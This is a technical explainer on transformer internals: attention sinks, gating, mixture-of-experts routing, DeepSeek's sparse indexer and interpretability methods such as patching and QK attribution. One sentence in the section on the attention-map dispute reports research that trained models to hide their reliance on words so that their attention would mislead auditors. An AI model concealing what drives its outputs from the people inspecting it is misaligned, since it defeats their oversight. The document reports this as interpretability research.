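Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their effect on the whole network. If attention layers mix too much information between positions, the token vectors become hard to tell apart. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this to stirring dollops of paint until a single colour remains. Sharp attention slows the mixing but cannot stop it, because every token still gets some weight. A sink slows it further by weakening everything that passes through the head. Information that passes through two heads whose gates are each 10% open arrives at 1% of the strength it would have had with both gates fully open.

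In one test, Barbero's group changed a word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and tracked how the other tokens' vectors changed. The effect spread more widely when they removed the first token. This fits the explanation, but Gemma was trained with that token in place, so removing it may also have disturbed the model in other ways.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives a more specific, mathematical reason. It considers a task in which each sequence contains a starting marker, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger's own. At every other position, it must output zero. The paper proves that for a single softmax attention layer, as the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the marker must approach 100% at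 every position except the trigger, on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a position that should output zero gives substantial weight to an ordinary token. The output has to be near zero on every input, including at positions with very few tokens before them, so it isn't enough for the values of several tokens to cancel on one input. The value matrix must therefore map that ordinary token to something close to zero. But the layer uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the output has to reflect the average content of ordinary tokens, which is impossible if their values are close to zero. The marker's value can be zero because it has no content that the output needs to include.

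The theorem assumes a fixed sequence length, one head per layer, no MLPs and no residual stream. For a network with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also trained networks with several heads and a residual stream, and sinks appeared in only some of the heads. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does, but the proof does not show how many heads in a language model do anything similar.

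A head doesn't need a sink if its weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructed a layer without softmax that sets negative scores to zero and uses the remaining scores as weights. The layer solves the task exactly with no attention on the marker. Networks trained with this kind of attention also learned the task without sinks.

The training objective also affects how much attention the first token receives. Rizwan and colleagues trained an eight-layer softmax model with about a million parameters to find a value in a sequence of symbols. When they also trained it to predict the next symbol at every position, it gave the first token 31.6% of its attention. When they trained it only on the answer, this fell to 4.9%, and the model found the value about as often. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. But the architecture matters too, because Ran-Milo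 also removed the sink by replacing only the softmax attention function. A more cautious reading is that sinks form when a softmax head must produce useful output at many positions but has something to fetch at only a few.

### Giving each head its own gate

If a sink is an improvised gate, a model with a real one should have less need of it. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested this by training versions of the 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. In the most successful version, a sigmoid computes a gate from the current position's vector and multiplies the head's output by it:

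g = sigmoid(W_g xᵢ), output at i = W_O (g ⊙ (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ))

The symbol ⊙ means each number in the head's output has its own gate. Other versions each changed one property of this design. The table includes each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
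| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Separate, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

A shared gate leaves most of the sink in place because one head can find a match at a token where another finds none. The gate can't silence one without silencing the other, so each head still has to attend to the first token when it finds no match. Giving each head its own gate, even a single number, removes most of that need. A gate on the values has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the token supplying the information rather than the position receiving it. The last row of the table shows that a gate must also be able to close.

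Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but a sink does not require activations that large. The gate on the values cut the largest activations by almost 90%, yet the first token still received nearly 30% of the attention.

Removing the sink is not the main reason predictions improve. The shared gate achieved 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity, and even the gate that couldn't close achieved about half. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity. The value and output matrices otherwise act as one linear map, and a gate between them makes the head more expressive.

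### Sinks in very long texts

The gated models had a clearer advantage on long inputs. Qiu's group took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further to extend their context to 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN, which adjusts the rotary position encoding, to reach 128,000. Before YaRN, the gated and ungated models scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long inputs. After YaRN, the gated model scored 72.9 at that length and the ungated model scored 37.9. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7.

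The near-tie shows that a sink does not necessarily hurt a model at lengths it was trained on. The researchers hypothesize that changing the position encoding disrupts the attention scores a sink depends on, while a gate computed from the current token is less affected. They measured first-token attention on ordinary test text, so their results do not show where attention went in the longest RULER inputs.

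Several newer models include a replacement for the sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned constant to the sum in the softmax denominator. This constant takes up weight as a sink would, but it has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gates like those in the experiment. DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned constant, but Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention.

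Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, accepts a million tokens and combines 24 layers of gated attention with 69 layers of linear attention, which keep a running summary of fixed size. Rizwan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had measured attention sinks in such a design at that length. They have published a protocol for testing Kimi K3 but no results. Their experiments used models with about a million parameters and inputs of at most 768 tokens.

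In those small models, a gate lowered first-token attention from 31.6% to 26.1%. Three training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so this drop is little evidence of an effect. The gates were also still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model. The effect of gating on sinks at a million tokens remains unknown.

### Heads as a mixture of experts

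Fu and colleagues compare the heads in a layer to the expert subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, with the sink as the router. They estimate each head's importance by averaging its gate over many tokens, and find that some heads' gates are open most of the time while many others stay nearly closed, a pattern they call head collapse. This fits earlier findings they cite that removing more than a quarter of the heads can leave accuracy intact.

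Adding a penalty for uneven use of heads during training raised the average benchmark score of an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters from 45.5 to 46.8. The penalty raised the score of a version with explicit gates from 46.3 to 47.7, and that of a version with a learned constant in the denominator only from 46.4 to 46.5. Some of the idle capacity was therefore usable, though the gains were small.

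The comparison with experts is inexact because an ordinary router runs only a few experts, while the model computes every head. Each head also sets its gate with its own softmax, so all the heads in a layer can be open or closed together. A low average gate value doesn't mean a head is unimportant, since a head that responds only to apostrophes will be closed on most tokens but may still matter whenever an apostrophe appears.

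### What a large weight means on an attention map

An attention map shows the weights αᵢⱼ as a grid, with a bright cell for each large weight. In a softmax model without gates, a bright column under the first token more often means that the head is adding little to the output than that the token is important. The length of αᵢⱼvⱼ is a better guide to what a token contributes, because it is small when the value vector vⱼ is small, even if the weight is large.

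Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest creates the opposite error. In the earlier example with the sink at 8, "Sally" has less than 2% of the attention. After rescaling it has 87%, so a head that contributes almost nothing looks like one that has found a relevant token.

Other tokens can also be sinks, and Fu and colleagues suggest identifying them by a large weight combined with a short value vector. Punctuation marks often attract attention, but they can also hold information gathered from the words before them, so a large weight there may reflect a real transfer of information. In a model with explicit gates, the attention map alone can't show whether a head is active, even when the first token gets little weight. A head may put 90% of its weight on one relevant word while its gate, which the map does not show, is nearly closed.

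## Routers and indexers that pick a few candidates and skip the rest

A standard attention head scores every earlier token, and even the least relevant one adds a little to the head's output. Many recent language models also use a small learned function to score a set of candidates, then keep the few with the highest scores and skip the rest. In a mixture-of-experts layer the candidates are subnetworks, and in sparse attention they are earlier tokens. Engineers introduced both methods to save computation.

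### How a router picks experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, where an ordinary layer has one. The router holds a learned vector eᵢ for each expert and scores that expert by a dot product with the current token's vector x:

sᵢ = eᵢ · x

The program runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream. If k is 2 and the router picks experts 1 and 2, the update is

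x ← x + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router picks experts 1 and 2, and a softmax over their two scores gives weights of about 73% and 27%. Experts 3 and 4 do not run. Some models instead take the softmax over all four scores, which gives the chosen experts weights of about 64% and 24%, and others apply a sigmoid to each score separately.

Hard selection makes the output jump. If expert 3's score rises slowly from 0, nothing changes until it passes expert 2's score of 1. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, and its weight goes from zero to 27% at once. The company DeepSeek encountered such jumps in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. The programs for generating text and training the model differ slightly, so they can send the same input to different experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training with the same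 experts chosen during generation was crucial for stability.

Skipping most experts saves a lot of computation. The bigger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 384 experts in each layer and runs six of them per token, plus one shared expert that always runs. It uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, for any given token.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to score slightly higher early in training processes more tokens, improves faster and so scores even higher. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that rarely used experts get too little gradient to learn much. This imbalance, called routing collapse, wastes parameters. It also slows computation when the experts are on different machines, because the other machines have to wait for the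 busiest one.

An older remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L_balance = α (f₁P₁ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the expert's share of the tokens, scaled so that an even share is 1, Pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the term. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient, so the term affects training only through Pᵢ. It pushes each expert's scores down in proportion to the expert's load, whether or not that expert was the best one for those tokens. A large α harms predictions, and a small one leaves the load uneven.

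Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a bias that affects only which experts are selected. After each batch, the training program raises the bias of every underused expert by a small fixed step and lowers that of every overused one. In the example, a bias of 1.5 lifts expert 3 from 0 to 1.5, past expert 2, so experts 1 and 3 run. Their weights still come from the original scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to about 88% and 12%. If the bias also counted in the weights, expert 3 would get 38%. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) also stresses the separation between selection and weighting.

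In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer handled on average 72% more tokens than an even share with the loss term, and 4% more with the bias. The bias mainly improved balance, as perplexity improved only from 9.56 to 9.50, and from 7.97 to 7.92 in a model three times as large. DeepSeek-V4 combines the bias with a very weak loss term that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text.

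A more radical method lets each expert choose its tokens. Every expert takes the same number of tokens, choosing those that score highest for it, so the load is exactly even. But whether an expert takes a token then depends on later tokens, which the causal mask is meant to hide. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token, these choices could leak about 50 bits to each position, while identifying the next token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. A model that learned to exploit the leak would predict well in training but lose the advantage when generating text, because the later tokens would not yet exist.

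### How a router learns from the winners alone

A small change in a losing expert's score usually leaves the selection as it was, so top-k selection gives that score no gradient. The router learns through the weights of the winners. With experts 1 and 2 chosen and a softmax over their scores, raising s₁ slightly changes the layer's output at a rate of

g₁g₂ (E₁(x) − E₂(x))

If moving the output from E₂(x) towards E₁(x) would improve the prediction, training raises s₁ and lowers s₂. Over many tokens, an expert that keeps doing worse than its partners falls in the ranking.

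This signal contains no information about what experts 3 and 4 would have produced. In models that take the softmax over all the experts, the scores of unselected experts do get a gradient because they appear in the denominator, but it indicates only whether the selected experts' combined output should be larger or smaller. Balancing therefore has a useful side effect, because the bias of 1.5 sends expert 3 a token it would not otherwise have received, and the router can then learn from the result.

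The router and the experts train on each other's results, so errors can reinforce themselves. While training DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the loss that consistently came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. It helped prevent the jumps by selecting experts with a slightly older copy of the network's weights and using the current weights for the rest of the computation. DeepSeek says it does not yet fully understand why this works.

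### An indexer that ranks earlier tokens

DeepSeek-V3.2 applies hard selection to attention. Before the attention heads in a layer run, a small scorer called the indexer rates each earlier token s for the current token t:

Iₜₛ = w₁ ReLU(q₁ · kₛ) + … + w_H ReLU(q_H · kₛ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The indexer computes its H queries and their weights from token t and its key from token s, with matrices separate from those of the main attention. The program keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all the attention heads in the layer use only these. The indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers, so each score takes little compute. It also doesn't apply a softmax across tokens, as *StreamIndex* (2026) points out, so other tokens can't lower a token's score, though they can push that token out of the top 2,048.

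*LatentIndex* (2026) notes that the language-modelling loss can't train the indexer, because top-k selection passes no gradient back to it. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate the main model's attention. During a 1,000-step warm-up, the main model stayed frozen and attended to every token. For each position, DeepSeek summed the attention weights across all heads, rescaled the totals to sum to one, and trained the indexer to bring a softmax of its scores closer to this target. DeepSeek then switched on selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps. The indexer kept learning from attention, but only on the tokens it had selected, so wrongly leaving out a token produced no direct correction.

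The warm-up gives an indexer a target based on all the candidates, which a router lacks. Running all 384 experts on every token to find the best six would take far more computation.

Adding up attention across heads can still preserve a token that only one head attends to strongly. Suppose a model has 128 heads. A token that gets more than a sixteenth of one head's attention has more than 1/2,048 of the total, and fewer than 2,048 tokens can have that much. An indexer that reproduced the target exactly and kept the top 2,048 tokens would therefore always keep it. Real indexers only approximate the target, and a token that gets less than a sixteenth of each head's attention has no such guarantee.

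At the end of a 128,000-token text, each head compares its query with 2,048 keys, about a sixtieth of the total. Selection also limits dilution. By the formula given earlier, a token needs a score lead of 14.0 to hold 90% of a head's attention against 128,000 equally scored competitors, but only 9.8 against 2,047.

The indexer still has to scan the whole text, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that it repeats this scan at every layer. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), selection takes more time than attention when a model generates text from a long context. Neighbouring layers select largely the same tokens, so the paper proposes letting a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection.

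DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list instead. In about half its layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry and selects among the entries. In a million-token text, the larger model selects 1,024 of the 250,000 entries. Most of the other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. At a million tokens, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 would need, and 10% of the memory for keys and values.

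### When the indexer misses a token

A token outside the selection gets a weight of exactly zero from every head in that layer. Its information can still get through if another layer selects the token or a later token has already copied its content. DeepSeek-V4 also includes the most recent 128 tokens regardless of their scores. But because neighbouring layers make similar selections, a token missed in one layer is more likely to be missed in the next.

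Average test scores fall little with sparse attention. DeepSeek found no substantial loss when it compared an experimental version of V3.2 with the model it came from, and the experimental version scored four points higher on an independent test with long documents. That version had also trained on another 946 billion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse attention.

Two later studies of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model made its selection less accurate to save time or memory. *SPIN* (2026) skips up to half the blocks of stored entries and so misses some that the full indexer would have picked. On RULER, the miss rate reached 49% at the 99th percentile, but the score fell by only 1.24 points. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) kept only the sign of each number in the stored index, which takes one bit. The model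 then succeeded in 228 of 480 attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 234 before, a difference small enough to be chance.

Many of the selected entries therefore seem to be dispensable, but the model may still need particular ones. *AttentionIndex* (2026) rates faster indexers by recall, the share of the full indexer's selection that they recover. Missing one of 2,048 tokens lowers recall by 0.05 percentage points, whether the token is a comma or the number the user asked for.

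*LiteTopK* (2026) reports that methods that add sparse attention to a finished model without training the model further typically lose noticeable accuracy.

### What experts specialise in

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts divide the work by topic, such as biology or computer code, or by token and syntax. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts have a role narrower than a topic and less mechanical than recognising a token. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert added most to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's role. They then used a second prompt to test whether the description could separate new passages that used the expert from passages that did not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, one expert closed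 brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX and another continued chemical names after endings such as "-amine". A few experts did match a topic, such as patents and legal text.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found less specialization. They used sparse autoencoders to identify the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, then grouped those features by meaning. An expert devoted to one domain should have all 20 in a single group, while a random assignment would spread them over about 17. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. This suggests that a typical expert handles a mixture of mostly unrelated things.

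Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so an expert can handle several of them with little interference, much as features share dimensions in superposition. Balancing also pushes tokens from the same topic towards different experts, especially when a training batch covers few topics.

The two findings are less opposed than they look. A description based on an expert's 20 strongest passages will favour the expert's most prominent function, whereas the autoencoder features cover more of the reasons a token might be routed to that expert. An expert could close LaTeX brackets and also process several other kinds of text where it has a smaller effect on the stream.

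The first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4 route each token by its identity alone. A fixed formula, rather than a learned router, assigns experts to each vocabulary entry, so "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money.

### Does changing the routing change behaviour?

Herbst's team tested their descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE, using 20 new sentences per expert. For an expert that seemed to complete idioms, they used "the elephant in the room" and measured how much the expert raised the logit of "room" when the model processed the preceding "the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so this means little more than that the router selected the expert, which would happen by chance only about one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was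 idle 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an expert with an average load is idle 87.5% of the time. The team also measured contributions without changing any of them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, did intervene. They sorted the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU into nine domains and recorded the routing in three models. In each layer they examined closely, two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight, and largely the same experts did so in every domain. The researchers call such a group a standing committee. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they then blocked the committee in one layer at a time:

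| Blocked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Blocking these experts clearly changes behaviour, but the researchers did not block other, equally busy experts for comparison. Removing any experts that carry much of a layer's output might do similar damage. The errors also suggest that the model lost more than knowledge, because only about 5% of the answers given were right with layer 26 blocked, while guessing among four options would get 25% right.

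The committee may appear in every domain partly because of how the researchers measured routing. By default, they recorded it at the last token of each question. If the prompts ended in the same way, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the routers received similar vectors whatever the subject.

Smaller experiments allow more precise interventions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied experts that can each write only one direction to the residual stream. About 15% of them specialised in a single concept, such as time, geography or money, and intervening on individual experts steered the output. The interventions worked about as well with ordinary linear routers as with the paper's own design. In earlier work by the same group, five routing structures had produced language models of equal quality. Training can apparently divide the work among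 experts in many equally good ways, but in a trained model the choice of expert still affects the output.

An expert can have a broad effect even when routing is good. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) used an artificial task in which the researchers knew the hidden cause of every input. The choice of experts carried about three nats of information about the cause, enough to tell roughly 20 equally likely causes apart. Yet removing one expert's contribution affected a wider range of causes in an ordinary mixture-of-experts network than in one that gave each expert its own output coordinates.

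### Why a router is not a central controller

A router scores the experts before any of them has run, so it can't compare their outputs as a central controller would. Each score is a fixed linear function of one token's vector at one layer. The router scores each token separately, and its choice affects routers in later layers only through what the chosen experts add to the residual stream.

By the time a token's vector reaches a learned router, attention has brought in information from earlier text, so the routing of "bank" can depend on whether the passage is about rivers. The router can also use a feature that represents the overall task, but only if other components have already written one into the vector, because the router has no other information about the task.

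The selection bias makes the choice depend even less on the current token. In the worked example, the router picks expert 3 over expert 2 because it sent expert 3 too few tokens in earlier training batches.

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the standing committee as a "domain-invariant control layer". They point out that words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activate the same committee members. Experts that process common grammar would show the same pattern, and blocking them would also do widespread damage. It would be evidence of control if changing the committee's output redirected later tokens or layers to different experts in a way that suited the task, but the blocking experiment measured only the answers.

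DeepSeek's indexer comes closer to inspecting candidates, since it scores every earlier token before the program selects 2,048 of them. But it scores each token separately, and it was trained to rank them by imitating the attention heads. Those heads still divide the weight among the selected tokens.

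## How researchers find out why a model attended where it did

Attention weights are easy to obtain because the model computes them on every run. They show where a head attended, but not whether the output depended on the attended token or why the query and key matched. Researchers test whether the output depended on a token by changing something inside the model and running it again. They split the head's attention score into parts to learn why the head favoured that token.

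### The dispute over attention maps

Early studies often read attention maps as explanations. If a classifier of film reviews puts most of its weight on "brilliant", that word seems to be the reason for a positive rating. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on a range of language tasks by comparing the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to a slight change in the word's vector, and how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. The weights did not consistently agree with either measure.

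Jain and Wallace also looked for other attention weights that would produce the same prediction. They shuffled the original weights, then searched for the set that differed most from the original while keeping the output nearly the same. They found many alternatives with both methods, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

The kind of network matters. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism on top of a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each position's vector already contains information about the surrounding words. If the vectors at "brilliant" and at the next word, "and", are nearly the same, the way the weight is split between them barely affects the weighted sum. Moving all the weight from "brilliant" to "and"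 would then hardly change the prediction, even though the attention map would look completely different.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such alternatives do not make the learned weights uninformative. One of their objections was that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and set each one freely, which gave alternatives the trained model would never have produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible.

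"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) showed that a text classifier can sometimes be trained to make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. But when the researchers froze the weights and used them to guide a simple diagnostic network, these adversarial weights performed poorly, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about which words matter. The researchers also gave every word the same weight. If a classifier does as well with equal weights, it doesn't need attention, and the dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

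Later work found that how freely attention weights can vary depends on the task. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to put little weight on a chosen set of words while still relying on them, so even a model's real weights could mislead an auditor. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention on those tasks.

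Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, which the early studies had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful, and researchers can only find out whether it is faithful by intervening on the model. In a 2019 test, Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT in turn. Most contributed little, and the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that a map alone does not establish what a prediction depended on. Their broader conclusion went further than their experiments, since researchers can still use a map to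 choose which tokens and heads to test.

### Changing a component and running the model again

A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a good model continues with "Mary". Researchers usually measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

In ablation, researchers remove a head's output and measure how far this difference falls. The simplest way is to set the output to zero, but if the head normally adds much the same vector to every text, later layers then receive input unlike any in training. The difference may fall for that reason rather than because information about Mary was lost. Replacing the output with its average over many texts avoids much of this problem, but it can't reveal the effect of a head whose contribution is that constant vector.

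Ablating one head at a time also misses redundancy. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either is enough, removing just one changes little, so both look unimportant. There are 10,296 possible pairs among 144 heads, and testing them all can still miss redundancy among three. Later heads can also compensate for the one that was removed.

Activation patching is a narrower test that uses two prompts differing in one respect. Draye, Lei and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). A clean prompt leads to the right answer, and a corrupted prompt leads to a different one. For example, the clean prompt might be "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs both prompts, then repeats the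 clean run with one head's output copied from the corrupted run. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and copying the head's output lowers it from 3 to 1. That head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the prompts, or a third.

Patching disturbs the model less than zeroing does because both runs use real activations. But it detects only what differs between the prompts. A head that registers that a name should come next produces the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without it. What the test can find therefore depends on the choice of corrupted prompt.

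Activation patching also doesn't show which later component uses the head's output. Path patching does, because it replaces that output in only one place, such as the key of one later head, while everything else that reads the stream still gets the original. It can therefore distinguish an earlier head that changes where a later head attends from one that changes what the later head copies. Path patching requires many tests, about one run of the model per connection according to Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) in *Every Component is a Lookup*. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Testing query, key and value separately brings the total to 28,512 connections, not counting the MLP layers.

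Direct logit attribution takes much less compute because it changes nothing in the model and needs only one run. It measures how much each head or MLP layer added directly to the chosen token's logit, so it misses indirect effects. In the Aunt Sally text, the answer depends on the heads that record "the previous token was Aunt", but those heads write at the position of "Sally" and not at the last position, so their direct contribution is exactly zero. The method can also assign a large contribution to a head when a later layer cancels that contribution.

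Chen and colleagues try to recover the indirect effects without interventions. Their method starts from the direct contributions and passes credit backwards, through the keys, queries and values of each head and the neurons of each MLP layer, until all of it reaches input tokens. On 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, it gave the right name the most credit 97% of the time in GPT-2. It also recovered three connections between heads that researchers had found by path patching. But the credit can be divided by more than one reasonable rule, and the paper compares six. Where the circuit is not already known, the method's results need to be checked by intervention.

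### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Path patching can show that an earlier head changes a later head's key, but it doesn't identify the information that made the key match the query. Neither do methods that split an attention layer's output into features, because they take the attention weights as given. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried to learn matching pairs of query and key features directly, and reported the results in *Progress on Attention*, an informal note from Anthropic. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand features for continuing repeated sequences, and the learned features together did not reproduce the model's attention well.

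Kamath and colleagues took a more direct route, which they call QK attribution. They start with features that sparse autoencoders have already found in the residual stream, and write the stream at the query position i and at the key position j as

xᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + b + rᵢ

xⱼ = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + b + rⱼ

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the feature directions, f and g are the strengths of the features at the two positions, b is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds everywhere, and r is the part of the stream that it fails to reproduce. Substituting both sums into the attention score xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W is again W_Qᵀ W_K / √d, gives

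sᵢⱼ = the sum over all pairs (m, n) of fₘ gₙ (wₘᵀ W wₙ), plus the terms that contain b or r

Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. The factor wₘᵀ W wₙ depends only on the trained weights and measures how well the head matches the two features. The strengths fₘ and gₙ depend on the text. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and most contribute little. The researcher sorts the pairs by the size of their contribution and reads the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

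The terms with b also help explain the score. If the product of the query's constant part and a key feature for names is large, the head tends to attend to names whatever the current token is. The terms with r show how much of the score the features leave unexplained. If a model normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys, the features have to go through a linear version of that step first. Rotary position encoding makes W depend on the distance between the tokens, so position also affects the score.

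Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" produces these scores, with invented numbers:

| Query side and key side | Score for "Sally" | Score for "visiting" |
|---|---|---|
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" with the same feature | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Constant part with "first name" | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Constant part with constant part | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All other terms | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The largest term for "Sally", the 5.0 from the two constant parts, doesn't affect the attention weights, because every token gets the same 5.0 and softmax cancels it. "Sally" gets about 74 times the weight of "visiting" because its total is 4.3 points higher, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two name features.

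Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains a single score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the others, so a full explanation may also have to cover why the other positions scored lower. The method can decompose the score at every position, and the decomposition includes negative terms, but in 2025 they had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory ones, so someone had to look through the lists.

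### Head loadings

A model with thousands of heads produces too many scores to examine them all. To find the ones that matter, Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a map of how the model arrived at one output. Its nodes are features active on the prompt, and an edge between two nodes measures how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one. For the Aunt Sally text, an earlier version of the graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the answer. This showed only that the model had copied the name from there, because the method held the attention weights fixed and added up all the heads.

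Dividing an edge among heads is difficult when its two features are many layers apart. At each layer in between, the information may pass through any head or stay where it is. With 12 heads per layer and five layers, that makes 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. The part of an edge that a head carries, its head loading, is then

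loading = αₜₛ × fₛ fₜ (wₜᵀ W_O W_V wₛ)

where s marks the source feature and its position, t the target, and αₜₛ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A head has a high loading if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The price of the shorter edges is that contributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

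Researchers use head loadings to choose which attention heads to examine, then use QK attribution to find possible reasons those heads attended where they did. To test a reason, they strengthen or weaken a feature only where the chosen heads compute their queries or keys. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

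Several heads often contribute to the same edge. Jermyn and colleagues compared two ways of imitating an attention layer with learned features, one that let each feature draw on a mixture of heads and one that limited each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that some of the behaviours researchers want to identify are spread over several heads.

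### Contrasts, sparser models and narrow channels

QK attribution needs a trained autoencoder for every layer, and its explanations can be no better than the features those autoencoders learn. Three recent methods avoid that requirement.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use contrasts that the researcher designs. In one of their tests, a prompt lists objects in boxes and then asks which box holds the jam. A head might find the box by the word "jam" or by the jam's place in the list. To isolate the place in the list, Lee and colleagues pair the query with keys whose place matches and with keys whose place doesn't, and keep everything else the same on average. For each pair, they multiply every number in the query by every number in the key, which gives a matrix. They then compute

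ΔC = average matrix for matching pairs − average matrix for non-matching pairs

Anything the two kinds of pair share cancels out. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts, then gives the query and key directions that the head uses to match places in the list, and how many there are.

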